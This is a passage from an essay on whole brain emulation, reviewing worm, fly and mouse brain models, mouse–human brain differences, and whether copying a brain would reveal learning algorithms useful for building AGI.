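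Superintelligent AI would trace neurons almost for free and could design better experiments and simulations. What remained would be mostly physical work:

1. Laboratories would have to grow neurons to learn how their synapses change, and each batch takes one to three months to mature.
2. They would then scan and emulate at least one mouse to check that they were collecting the right information. This would take at least several months, even if each round of testing took only two.
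3. They would scan a human brain. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks at minimum. Finishing the scan in a year would need about 16,000 fast light microscopes, and finishing in three months would need about 64,000.

On this schedule, the mouse is a test run for the human, so people would have only months to learn from it. The six-month figure assumes about $10 billion of equipment and that everything works the first time. More than a year is more realistic, according to the memo.

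In his Asimov Press article, Schons is less optimistic about how much AI could help. He argues that emulation involves dozens of sequential steps, many of them limited by chemistry and by skills that take years of practice. Speeding up some steps would leave the others as bottlenecks.

If the memo is right, AGI would exist before anyone emulated a mouse brain, so the short interval between mouse and human emulation would not affect the original forecast. AI that falls short of AGI could lengthen that interval. It might automate proofreading and bring mouse emulation forward by years, but a human brain would still need 2,400 times as much microscope time as a mouse brain.

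The best early sign that mouse emulation is near would be a model that uses only data on the brain's wiring and molecules to predict correctly how a mouse's neurons respond when experimenters switch some of them on or off. A complete mouse connectome would be weaker evidence, since scientists have had a worm's since 1986 and still can't emulate the worm. Researchers could test the model on a cubic millimetre of cortex by recording the responses before they map the tissue. If its predictions also held up in parts of the brain that researchers hadn't used to build it, emulating the rest of the mouse would mostly depend on having enough microscopes and money.

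## Whether running a copy of a brain explains how it works

A team might emulate a mouse brain neuron by neuron and still not know how a mouse learns a maze. Robin Hanson thinks engineers can copy a brain this way without understanding it as a whole, in which case insight would come after the emulation, if at all. Byrnes thinks they will have to work out what the brain's parts are doing before any copy runs properly. If so, somebody may use that understanding to build brain-inspired AGI before the emulation is finished.

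### Copying a brain part by part

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes quotes an argument from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Evolution designed brains to process signals reliably, so Hanson expects the parts of a cell that carry signals to be largely isolated from everything else inside it. He says this isolation is what made useful artificial ears and eyes possible. He argues that once engineers know how each brain cell turns inputs into outputs, they can copy all the cells and so reproduce the brain's signal processing, which is just the sum of what its cells do.

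Hanson's argument requires very detailed knowledge of single cells, and he allows up to a thousand years to get it. But it doesn't require anyone to know what millions of cells do together.

Davidad set out a more specific plan in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online dialogue with Anders Sandberg and two others. He infers that thinking depends on synapses and on electrical activity in cell membranes, because people can react too quickly for chemicals to spread much further than across a synapse. He would therefore map the neurons and measure how much of each important protein their membranes contain. A machine learning team would then find a way to turn such maps into equations that predict the neurons' activity. He would test the method on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory.

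The plan doesn't require anyone to discover the brain's algorithms, so Byrnes's tentative reading of Davidad seems fair. Davidad had serious doubts about the plan. He gave about a 70% chance that membrane proteins would delay it and about a 30% chance that glia would.

### Why Byrnes expects understanding to come first

According to Byrnes, the program for a brain emulation would depend on how engineers made it. If they copy the brain part by part, the program is an enormous list of details, such as that neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse. If they reverse-engineer the brain, the program contains readable learning algorithms, with variables such as "value function". A scan of a particular person then supplies huge tables of numbers that hold what that person has learned. Those tables would be as hard to read as the list,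 but an AGI developer would need only the algorithms.

He thinks the list would be much harder to get right than it looks. When a mother suckles her young, for example, certain neurons release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes, which makes the milk flow. Anyone can describe this in a sentence, but researchers needed decades to build a model in which the pulses arise from the properties of the cells. The cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing synapses, so a team that recorded only the synapses would have missed them.

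Another example is the group of about thirty neurons that produces the rhythm driving a crab's or lobster's stomach. Researchers have known the wiring of these neurons for decades but still can't fully explain how the rhythm arises. (Byrnes takes this from a book and says he hasn't checked it.) An engineer who only needed a rhythm could generate one with a line of code.

Copying a brain looks easier than reverse engineering it if the brain builds many kinds of circuit from only a few kinds of component. Byrnes suspects that it has about as many kinds of component as kinds of circuit. For example, some synapses in the thalamus, deep in the brain, are unusual components that join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its signal backwards, through a dendrite. He thinks there can't be more than a few thousand kinds of circuit, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding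 genes to specify the whole body. If he is right about both, copying saves little work compared with reverse engineering.

A modeller who copies a brain without understanding it also has trouble finding mistakes. If the model behaves wrongly, she can't tell which of the thousands of details she left out is responsible. Someone who knows what a circuit is for can at least guess what is missing.

These examples are good evidence that copying is hard, but not that it is impossible. Researchers did eventually reproduce the oxytocin pulses in a model built up from cells. Byrnes and the people he disagrees with want the same first step, a human connectome with as much other data as possible.

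### What the worm shows

The roundworm should be the easiest animal to copy, since it has only 300 neurons and researchers published a map of their wiring in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues give several reasons why the map hasn't led to a full emulation.

The map combines parts of five different worms. Even worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections, so the map doesn't exactly match any real animal. It also leaves out how the neurons behave. Many of them probably send signals that vary smoothly in strength instead of spiking, and researchers have directly measured the electrical activity of only a few. Modellers have had to fill in some of the missing values from other species.

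Worm neurons also communicate outside the wiring. Randi and colleagues switched on single neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs in the worm's head. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that can affect cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with. The worm has over 300 kinds of neuropeptide, and Zanichelli and colleagues say no simulation includes them.

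Researchers have never made most of the measurements needed to copy the worm's brain, so the worm is weaker evidence than people often suppose for the claim that nobody can copy a brain without understanding it. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed to make these measurements by working out experimentally how every neuron turns inputs into outputs. Davidad listed finishing the work on the worm among the first things he would do with a billion dollars. If a team measured every neuron as Haspel and colleagues proposed and the model still failed to behave like a worm, that would be strong evidence against Hanson's view.

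The most complete worm model so far is BAAIWorm (Zhao and colleagues, 2024). It builds on OpenWorm, an international collaboration that aims to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, *OpenWorm*, 2014). In OpenWorm, the simulated neurons moved the body but received no feedback from it. BAAIWorm adds that feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons, a soft body with 96 muscles, and surroundings to crawl through.

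BAAIWorm reproduces one behaviour, the zigzag path by which a worm crawls towards an attractive chemical. Its neurons also tend to be active together in roughly the same combinations as in recordings of real worms. But the modellers adjusted the properties of the synapses to produce this match, so it is not an independent prediction. They checked the electrical behaviour of only five neurons against direct measurements.

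BAAIWorm is less successful as an explanation. When the modellers removed the synapses or the neurons' branches, activity broke down and the simulated worm crawled forward less well. This confirms that the connections matter, which was already widely accepted. Other synapse settings might also produce the zigzag for different reasons, so the model doesn't yet explain why a real worm moves this way.

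Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict worm activity without modelling the cells. Using recordings from 284 worms, the networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated that predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Such a network could become extremely accurate without anyone learning how a worm finds food.

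### How the fly model works

The fruit fly gives better evidence, because its connectome comes from a single animal and its neurons mostly spike. In Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. It is leaky because it gradually loses the input it has added up. Two equations describe it:

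dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, and V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV). The recent input, g, fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds, while the voltage responds more slowly, over about T = 20 milliseconds. When another neuron spikes, g rises by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two if that neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. This 0.275 mV is the model's only fitted number. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52 mV.

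Suppose neuron A has 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B. A single spike from A raises B's input by 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV, but this fades before B's voltage can catch up with it. Now suppose another neuron, C, has 50 inhibitory synapses onto B. Solving the equations gives these results:

| Signals arriving at B | Highest voltage above rest | Does B fire? |
|---|---|---|
| One spike from A | 4.3 mV | No |
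| Two spikes from A, 10 milliseconds apart | 7 mV, about 3 milliseconds after the second spike | Yes |
| The same two spikes, with C spiking at the same time as A's second | 5.8 mV | No |

### What the fly model predicts and explains

The model's predictions depend on the fly's actual wiring. When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the feeding organ fired every time. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

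The model's overall accuracy of 91% somewhat overstates how well it predicts. In the largest set of tests, the researchers switched on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for a feeding movement. The model correctly predicted the result for 101 of them. But only 14 types caused the movement, so always guessing "no movement" would have given the right answer for 92. Without this set of tests, the model's accuracy falls to 84%.

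The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, but only partly when the fly tasted a lot of sugar. Researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

A result about grooming comes closer to an explanation. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same relay neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the relay, and recordings from real flies matched this prediction. To find out why, the researchers looked inside the model and found three neurons, probably inhibitory, that receive signals from the second group and connect to the relay, much as C connects to B in the example. When they silenced these three neurons in the model, the second group could activate the relay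 too.

This result identifies a cause and what would happen without it, which a correct prediction alone does not. It was also much easier to find in a model than it would have been in a living fly, but Shiu and colleagues had not tested it in real flies. The circuit was easy to explain because they already knew which neurons started the grooming and which triggered it. In much of a mouse's cortex, nobody knows which neurons to start from.

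The model's mistakes bear on the dispute between Hanson and Byrnes. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend their feeding organ, but it doesn't have this effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues think Phantom works by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits feeding. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. Another type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Blocking an enzyme that Usnea neurons need to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the neurons.

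As Byrnes would expect, they could diagnose both failures because they knew what the feeding circuit was for. But the missing pieces were facts about cells, which better measurements could supply, as Hanson would expect. Modellers probably need enough understanding to tell which details matter, but that is much less than knowing how a brain learns or plans.

### Eon's fly in a virtual body

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, showed a video of a virtual fly that walks, wipes its antennae and eats simulated banana. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had connected a model of the whole brain to a body in a physics simulator. Eon released code for the brain, which is based on the 2024 model, but not for the new part, the link between brain and body.

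That link is important because the brain map doesn't include the fly's nerve cord, which contains much of the circuitry for moving its legs, so something else must turn the brain's commands into steps. If a separate controller does most of this, the walking is better evidence of how the controller works than of how the fly's brain works. Outsiders can't judge how much the controller does without seeing the code.

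Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result "a copy of a biological brain". Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, reports the company's claim that the virtual neurons' firing matches a real fly's with 95% accuracy. Shiu and colleagues' paper doesn't support this claim. They report that the model got 91% of experimental results right, but they say its exact firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The 95% may come from the tests on 106 types of neuron, since 101 out of 106 is also 95%, but those tests measured whether flies moved.

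The critics Wright cites mostly discuss consciousness. The neuroscientist Karl Friston calls it a "category error" to infer experience from a simulation, and Anil Seth compares it to expecting a simulated rainstorm to make a computer wet. Even if both are right, an emulation could still explain how a brain works. Friston's more relevant objection is that no computer will ever fully simulate the human connectome, because experience constantly changes the synapses. Eon's brain model is based on another model whose synapses never change.

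### Models that predict without being copies

Modellers can sometimes infer how strong each synapse is from the circuit's function instead of measuring it. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from a connectome and trained the unknown values until the model could estimate movement in videos. Although they used no recordings of neurons in the training, the model's neurons responded much as real ones had in experiments, including those that respond most strongly to one direction of motion.

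This success supports part of Byrnes's view, because the wiring was not enough and knowing what the circuit does supplied much of what was missing. But the method works only when someone already knows the circuit's task. Shiu and colleagues also point out that it used 734 adjustable values, whereas they needed one. The model suggests how the fly could compute motion from this wiring, but researchers still have to examine the trained network to find out how it does so.

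In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. After training on several mice, the network needed only a little data to predict a new mouse's responses. It could also predict responses to kinds of image that were not in its training data, such as moving dots. Because its internal connections aren't copied from the mouse's wiring, it is a simulation of part of the cortex, not an emulation.

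A model of this kind has still helped to explain how neurons in the cortex connect. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used one to work out what each of many neurons in the MICrONS mouse responds to, then compared the results with the wiring. Neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect than their closeness alone would predict. Responding to the same part of the scene does not raise the likelihood in this way. Researchers found this general rule about the cortex without an emulation.

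A commenter on Byrnes's post wants to take the approach much further by filming mice in a laboratory full of sensors and training a "digital mouse" on the data until it behaves like a real one. No neuroscience would be strictly necessary. This might work, but researchers would then have to explain the digital mouse as well as the real one, and the two might not work the same way.

### A chip that researchers could copy but not explain

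Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what researchers can learn from a perfect copy of a system. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed a real chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections. The simulation could run the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and Jonas and Kording could record from or remove any part of it.

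"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running three video games. Removing transistors one at a time had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games from starting in 1,560. Some of the other removals stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. Those transistors carry out simple operations that happened to matter for that game, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the chip has transistors for *Donkey Kong*. Other standard methods also found patterns in the data, but none revealed how the chip processes information.

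The simulation worked because transistors follow simple rules that engineers already know. It supports Hanson's point, since nobody had to understand the games to copy the chip. Byrnes's point is that the same approach may not work for a brain, because neurons are more varied and much less well understood. Either way, having a perfect copy of the chip didn't give Jonas and Kording an explanation of how it worked.

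They might have done better with different experiments. A researcher who suspected that the chip contained an adding circuit could feed it pairs of numbers and look for the sums. The maze experiments described earlier work this way, but somebody first had to invent the two learning rules they compare. If a mouse learns by a method that nobody has imagined, researchers could have every measurement they wanted and still not recognise it.

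### Copies that cannot learn

In most current models of whole brains, the strength of each synapse never changes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe several steps toward a realistic model. A model might first include changes in strength that last only seconds, then rules based on the timing of spikes, in which a synapse typically grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. The last step is to let connections grow and disappear.

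Modellers leave out learning mainly because they lack the data. A connectome shows the synapses at one moment but not the rules by which they change. Recordings would help, but even the longest cover less than a hundredth of an animal's life. Errors also matter more in a model that learns, because a slightly wrong learning rule adds more error to the synapses with each experience.

Some of these rules also work on timescales that a short experiment would miss. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Byrnes describes a possible mechanism from a 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum. A new taste starts two chemical processes in certain neurons within about half an hour, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. Someone who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only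 on the last few seconds would find the data baffling. Some learning may not happen at synapses. Another commenter on the Davidad dialogue mentions cases in worms where learning changes proteins inside the neuron.

Davidad accepts this limit. He wrote below the dialogue that a copy made by any process he knew of would "probably be unable to learn or form memories". Readers disagreed about how much that would matter. One suggested copying a mathematics prizewinner just before an exam, and guessed that the copy would do about as well as the original. Another replied that the prizewinner had done most of the learning in the months before the exam. A copy of a great physicist that was unable to learn or form memories would know a lot of physics but couldn't develop a new theory over several years.

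The second reader seems right about what AGI researchers would want from a brain. They already have networks that do impressive things with fixed parameters, and they would most like to know how an animal learns so much from so little experience. A mouse emulation with fixed synapses could still run a maze the mouse had learned before it died, and could briefly remember which way it had just turned. It might even show how a mouse uses a mental map to find a detour, but it couldn't show how the mouse made the map.

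Comparing two mice, one trained and one untrained, wouldn't easily avoid this problem. Mapping a brain destroys it, so technicians can't map the same mouse before and after training. If worms with nearly identical genes differ in up to half of their connections, two mice will probably differ in a vast number of ways unrelated to the maze.

### What would count as an insight

To help build AGI, an insight has to work as a short program that runs without the emulation and does something existing AI methods do worse or not at all.

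None of the results so far meets this standard. The three inhibitory neurons in the fly's grooming circuit may explain why one signal fails to get through, but AI researchers have long known that one unit can suppress another. The wiring rule in mouse cortex is more general, but nobody has shown that it makes a network learn better. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 paper, suggests that engineers could learn from the way a simulated worm combines "compact neural circuits" with constant feedback from its surroundings. That is reasonable advice for designing a robot, but it isn't specific enough to turn into a program.

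In the maze example, a convincing result would be a new rule for changing synapses that also works in an ordinary network with none of the mouse's inborn wiring. With this rule, the network might learn a new maze in about ten visits, while the best existing program, starting with the same information, needs several hundred.

The emulation would have helped only if the researchers couldn't have found the rule as easily in living mice, perhaps because they needed to replay the same visit thousands of times with different synapses frozen. If Byrnes is right, they would need to know the rule before the emulation could learn mazes. The first sign of success would then be a neuroscience laboratory producing an unusually good learning program, perhaps years before anyone finished emulating a mouse.

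## How mouse and human brains compare in cells and wiring

Even if researchers extracted a new learning rule from an emulated mouse, it might not be what makes humans intelligent. Human brains could contain cell or circuit types that mice don't have, and a mouse emulation couldn't show how those work. So far, researchers have found mostly the same cell types in both species, but in different proportions and with different shapes, connections and electrical behaviour.

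A difference between mouse and human brains matters to an AGI developer mainly if it changes the computation. If one human neuron did the job of ten mouse neurons, a mouse emulation would still show what the job is, and the developer could use more units. But if human circuits can learn things that mouse circuits couldn't learn at any size, the developer would need to study human tissue.

### Types of cell

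Researchers usually sort brain cells by gene activity. They extract the nuclei from a piece of tissue, measure the RNA in each one to see which genes are active, and use software to group nuclei with similar patterns. They can then match the groups in one species with those in another.

In *Conserved cell types with divergent features in human versus mouse cortex*, Hodge and colleagues (2019) identified 75 cell types among 15,928 nuclei from the human temporal lobe. They could match most of these with one mouse type or a small set of mouse types. But matching types often differed in how common they were, which layers they occupied and which genes they used. Their use of serotonin receptor genes differed especially strongly, which is a concern for testing psychiatric drugs on mice but probably matters little for AI.

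A larger comparison, *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse*, used more than 450,000 cell nuclei from the part of the cortex that controls movement. It describes about 100 cell types in each species, but researchers could align only 45 across all three. These 45 are broader groups whose finer types don't match one to one, so the lower number doesn't mean that half the human types are missing from the mouse. Of the marker genes that distinguish the main classes of neuron, humans share 39% with marmosets (small monkeys) and 27% with mice. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* likewise finds that most differences between species are in the finer subdivisions of cell types.

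Whole-brain atlases now exist as well. In 2023, Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million nuclei from about 100 places in the human brain into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. Yao and colleagues sorted about four million mouse cells into more than 5,300 clusters. The teams sampled and divided the cells differently, so the totals don't show that mice have more cell types. In both species, much of the variety is outside the cortex, in older regions such as the brainstem. This fits Byrnes's view that the cortex is fairly uniform, while the circuits for drives and reflexes are much more varied.

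Primates have some cell types that mice lack. *Multimodal Nature of the Single-cell Primate Brain Atlas* describes two in the primary visual cortex and suggests that such differences may explain primates' sharp eyesight and colour vision. A mouse emulation would lack these cells, but they seem to be specialised for vision, and nobody has linked them to reasoning.

The cells around neurons, such as glia, may differ more between mice and humans than the neurons do. *Evolutionary conservation and divergence of the human brain transcriptome* (Pembroke, Hartl and Geschwind, 2021) examined which genes tend to be active together in more than 15,000 samples from humans, other primates and mice. The cerebral cortex had diverged more than any other region, and glia more than neurons. *Conservation and divergence of cortical cell organization in human and mouse* (Fang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) mapped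 the activity of 4,000 genes in intact slices of human temporal cortex, which showed which cells were neighbours. Cells were layered much as in mice, but neurons and non-neuronal cells were in close contact more often in humans.

Larger neurons may need more glia only to feed and maintain them. If glia also help to process signals, human cortex could do much more of this glial processing than mouse cortex does. Gene activity data can't show which explanation is right, because they reveal what a cell is made of but don't measure what it computes.

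### Circuits

In *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex*, Loomba and colleagues (2022) used electron microscopes to trace the wiring in small samples of cortex from mice, macaques and humans. Interneurons, which are mostly inhibitory and connect to cells nearby, were about 2.5 times as common in humans as in mice. But the human interneurons made more of their connections with one another, so pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, did not receive much more inhibition.

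Interneurons that inhibit one another might keep a pattern of activity going for longer, which would help a person hold something in mind. Alternatively, a cortex with bigger neurons may need more interneurons to stay stable. Either way, the larger share of interneurons probably can't explain human reasoning by itself, since the macaque samples had a similar share, and rhesus monkeys, which are macaques, failed the relational matching tasks that some apes passed.

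*Of mice and men*, a 2025 modelling paper, instead concludes that human pyramidal cells form strongly connected subnetworks even though they are further apart than mouse ones, and attributes this to the shape of the human cells' dendrites. It compares computer models of the upper cortex in the two species, each a cylinder with a radius of 476 micrometres filled with neurons whose shapes come from real tissue. The human cylinder is much taller but contains fewer neurons, 15,124 against the mouse's 17,101.

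The models start from every place where an axon comes within 2 micrometres of a dendrite, and researchers disagree about which of these near-contacts to treat as synapses. Loomba and colleagues identified real synapses, but their samples were too small to contain all of a neuron's branches.

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe et al., 2024), from Google and Harvard, describes the largest piece of human cortex mapped at this level of detail. It is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that surgeons removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. It contains about 57,000 cells, including roughly 16,000 neurons, and about 150 million synapses. Dividing synapses by neurons gives about 9,400 per neuron, compared with about 4,400 for the MICrONS map of mouse cortex.

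This twofold difference is only suggestive. Many of the synapses belong to neurons whose cell bodies are outside the sample, and the mouse tissue is from the visual cortex. The detection software may also miss more synapses in one sample than in the other.

Shapson-Coe and colleagues also found that a few axons made up to about 50 synapses onto a single neuron, whereas most connections are weak. Such a strong connection might let one neuron reliably trigger another, perhaps for a response the person had practised many times. But nobody recorded the neurons' activity before the surgery, so the map can't show what these strong connections did. A single human sample also can't show whether they are unique to humans.

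At least one basic circuit looks the same in mice and humans. When a pyramidal cell in a rodent's cortex fires several times in a row, its effect on one kind of interneuron weakens with each spike, while its effect on another kind strengthens. The first kind therefore responds mainly to the start of a burst, and the second responds only if the burst continues. Kim and colleagues recorded from connected pairs of neurons in human brain tissue removed during surgery and found the same arrangement, a similarity that Wong, Chou and colleagues (2023) call striking in *Comparing mouse and human brains*. A mouse emulation that got this circuit right would therefore also contain a working part of human cortex.

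### Larger neurons

Individual mouse and human neurons differ most clearly in size. Many human neurons have to be longer because human cortex is about twice as thick, and in both species most pyramidal cells send a dendrite up to the top layer of the cortex to receive signals from distant regions (*Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*). *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives the total dendrite length per neuron. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the models in *Of mice and men*.

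| | Mouse | Human | Human ÷ mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the cortex | 1.2 mm | over 2.5 mm | 2.1 |
| Thickness of layers 2 and 3 | 0.24 mm | 1.07 mm | 4.6 |
| Dendrites of a pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3 | 5.5 mm (rodents) | 11.6 mm | 2.1 |
| Dendrites of a pyramidal cell in the hippocampus (area CA3) | 6.5 mm | 12.5 mm | 1.9 |
| Neurons per mm³ in layers 2 and 3 | 102,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 |
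| Interneurons as a share of those neurons | 16% | 30% | 1.9 |

Length affects how a neuron combines its inputs, because a signal fades as it travels along a dendrite. In a long dendrite of constant thickness, a steady voltage V₀ falls with distance x as:

V(x) = V₀ e^(−x/λ)

Here λ is the distance over which the voltage falls to 37% of its starting value. If λ is 0.5 mm, only 14% of the voltage remains after 1 mm. Since λ grows with the square root of the dendrite's thickness, a dendrite must be four times as thick to carry a signal twice as far with the same loss.

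Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues (2018) recorded directly from the dendrites of deep pyramidal cells in rat tissue and in human tissue from surgery. Distant dendrites had less influence on the cell body in human neurons than in rat neurons, even when those dendrites produced their own spikes. Human neurons were also less likely to fire in bursts. A more isolated dendrite could process its inputs semi-independently before passing on a result.

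The same group later compared these cells in ten mammalian species. Across nine of them, larger neurons had more of certain ion channels (the pores that let current through the membrane), which kept the total per volume of cortex roughly constant. Human neurons had far fewer than this pattern predicts, which is good evidence that they aren't just enlarged rodent neurons. However, the difference might only save energy, since neurons use a lot of energy pumping back the ions that leak through these channels.

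Some other differences in human neurons seem to make up for their greater size. Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues (2016) found in *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons* that the membranes of human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 store about half the usual charge for a given area and voltage. Changing the voltage therefore takes less current, so signals from distant synapses reach the cell body more effectively. Engineers can ignore this difference if it mainly lets a large neuron do what a small one already does.

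### What a single human dendrite can compute

Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded from human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 and found an unusual calcium-driven dendritic spike, which is probably the best candidate for a new operation. Unlike ordinary spikes, which are all-or-nothing, these were largest when the input only just reached the threshold and got smaller as the input increased.

A dendrite with this property can compute XOR, which means detecting when exactly one of two inputs is active. A simple unit that fires when the sum of its inputs reaches a positive threshold θ can't do this. For each input to make the unit fire alone, the input strengths w₁ and w₂ must both be at least θ. Their sum is then at least 2θ, so the unit also wrongly fires when both inputs are active. In the human dendrite, one input produces a large spike, and both together produce a much weaker one.

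The human spikes probably reduce the number of neurons needed without giving AI developers anything they lack, since artificial networks with two layers have computed XOR for decades. A mouse emulation might miss a single human neuron's ability to do the work of a small network. Farahany and Seth (2026), in *Xenocortical mice*, note that researchers haven't yet observed such complex dendritic integration in rodents. But a mouse could compute XOR with several neurons, and according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, modelling studies show that compartments with more ordinary nonlinear properties can also compute it.

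Extra compartments could matter more for learning. Synapses in one compartment can change in response to local activity, before the whole neuron responds. A neuron with many compartments might therefore store something new in one branch without disturbing what is stored in another. Artificial networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, and AI researchers have borrowed ideas from dendrites to reduce this problem. *Local processors*, a 2026 review of dendrites and AI, treats dendrites as central to how neurons adapt with experience.

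A mouse emulation could reveal how dendritic compartments work if mouse neurons have the same mechanism as human neurons but fewer compartments. Most of what scientists know about active dendrites already comes from rodents. Human dendrites may be divided further, though. *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons* reports many narrow points along them, which is puzzling because narrowing should weaken distant signals even more. The paper proposes that the narrow points create small compartments where inputs set off strong local events, which travel to the cell body more easily. If so, a human neuron may have many more semi-independent parts than its number of branches suggests.

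### Place cells

Some discoveries about how rodents think also hold in humans. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fired when the rat was in a particular place. These "place cells" suggested that the hippocampus contains a map of the animal's surroundings.

Ekstrom and colleagues tested the idea in humans in 2003. Seven epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons drove a virtual taxi around a small town. The researchers recorded 317 neurons, and some in the hippocampus fired at particular locations regardless of what the patient was looking at. Human hippocampal neurons have about twice as much dendrite as a mouse's, but they still represent place in much the same way. This is encouraging for the maze experiments described earlier, because a mouse's method of planning a route could well be close to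 ours.

The human hippocampus also contains neurons that respond to one particular person. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues described several, including one that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Mice can't read names, so no equivalent experiment is possible in them. The hippocampus may link whatever information the cortex supplies in both species, with the human cortex supplying more abstract information. Or human cells may represent concepts in a way that has no counterpart in mice. Place cells show that the first explanation is possible but don't prove it.

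### Mice with a cortex grown from human cells

In September 2026, a Stanford team published an experiment in which human cells functioned in a mouse's brain. Earlier grafts had been much smaller. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (2022), Revah, Gore and colleagues put organoids into newborn rats. The human neurons responded to sensory signals, and stimulating them with light could make trained rats seek a reward. But human neurons mature about 20 times more slowly than rodent neurons, so the animal's own cells took up most of the space.

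For the study *Developmental xenocortication using human-derived organoids in mice*, Kaganovsky and colleagues deleted a gene that the cortex and hippocampus need to form, which left the mice with about 2% of their cortex and little of their hippocampus. A few days after birth, the researchers injected four organoids into the empty space. Cottier reports in *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds* that each organoid had about 100,000 neurons, and that within a few months the graft had grown to about four million neurons. That is just under half the number in a normal mouse's neocortex.

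In seven mice measured after three months, human tissue made up 91.9% of the cortex by volume. Its axons extended through much of the mouse's nervous system, as far as the spinal cord. Waves of activity crossed the whole graft in about a tenth of a second, so its neurons were communicating. But Farahany and Seth say the activity looked more like that of a human fetus at mid-gestation than that of an awake animal.

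The team compared these mice with normal mice and with mice that had neither a cortex nor a graft. In a Y-shaped maze, a mouse that remembers where it has just been tends to explore somewhere else. The normal mice and those with grafts did this more often than chance would predict, while the mice with neither did not. The grafts didn't help with every task. Both altered groups were worse than normal mice at linking two stimuli separated by a short gap. The mice with grafts also spent less time in the middle of a dark chamber than either other group, and researchers usually take avoiding the middle as a sign of anxiety.

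The maze result suggests that human cortical neurons can be useful when connected to the rest of a mouse's brain. If they replaced a memory function that normally needs mouse cortex or hippocampus, this would fit Bostrom's idea of the cortex as a general learning device. But the graft could also have helped indirectly, for example by keeping the surrounding mouse tissue healthier. Switching the human neurons off during the test would help distinguish these two explanations. Alysson Muotri, a geneticist who wasn't involved, told Cottier that it is hard to separate the human neurons' activity from that of the mouse's own neurons.

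The experiment provides very little evidence about whether human cells make human thought possible. Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'* reports that the grafts never formed proper layers and, when the study ended, were about as mature as the brain of a six-month fetus. Sergiu Pașca, the senior author, said the team had seen no new abilities, which didn't surprise him at such an early stage. The grafts also lacked some of the cells needed for normal communication between the cortex and the thalamus. The researchers tested memory, movement and simple learning, and a mouse could pass all of these tests without reasoning about relations.

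Human brains contain von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells that rodents lack. Scientists have linked these cells to social and emotional life in humans, so they may be an example of something a mouse emulation couldn't show. But great apes, Old World monkeys, elephants and whales also have them, so they may have more to do with sending signals across a large brain than with anything specific to human thought.

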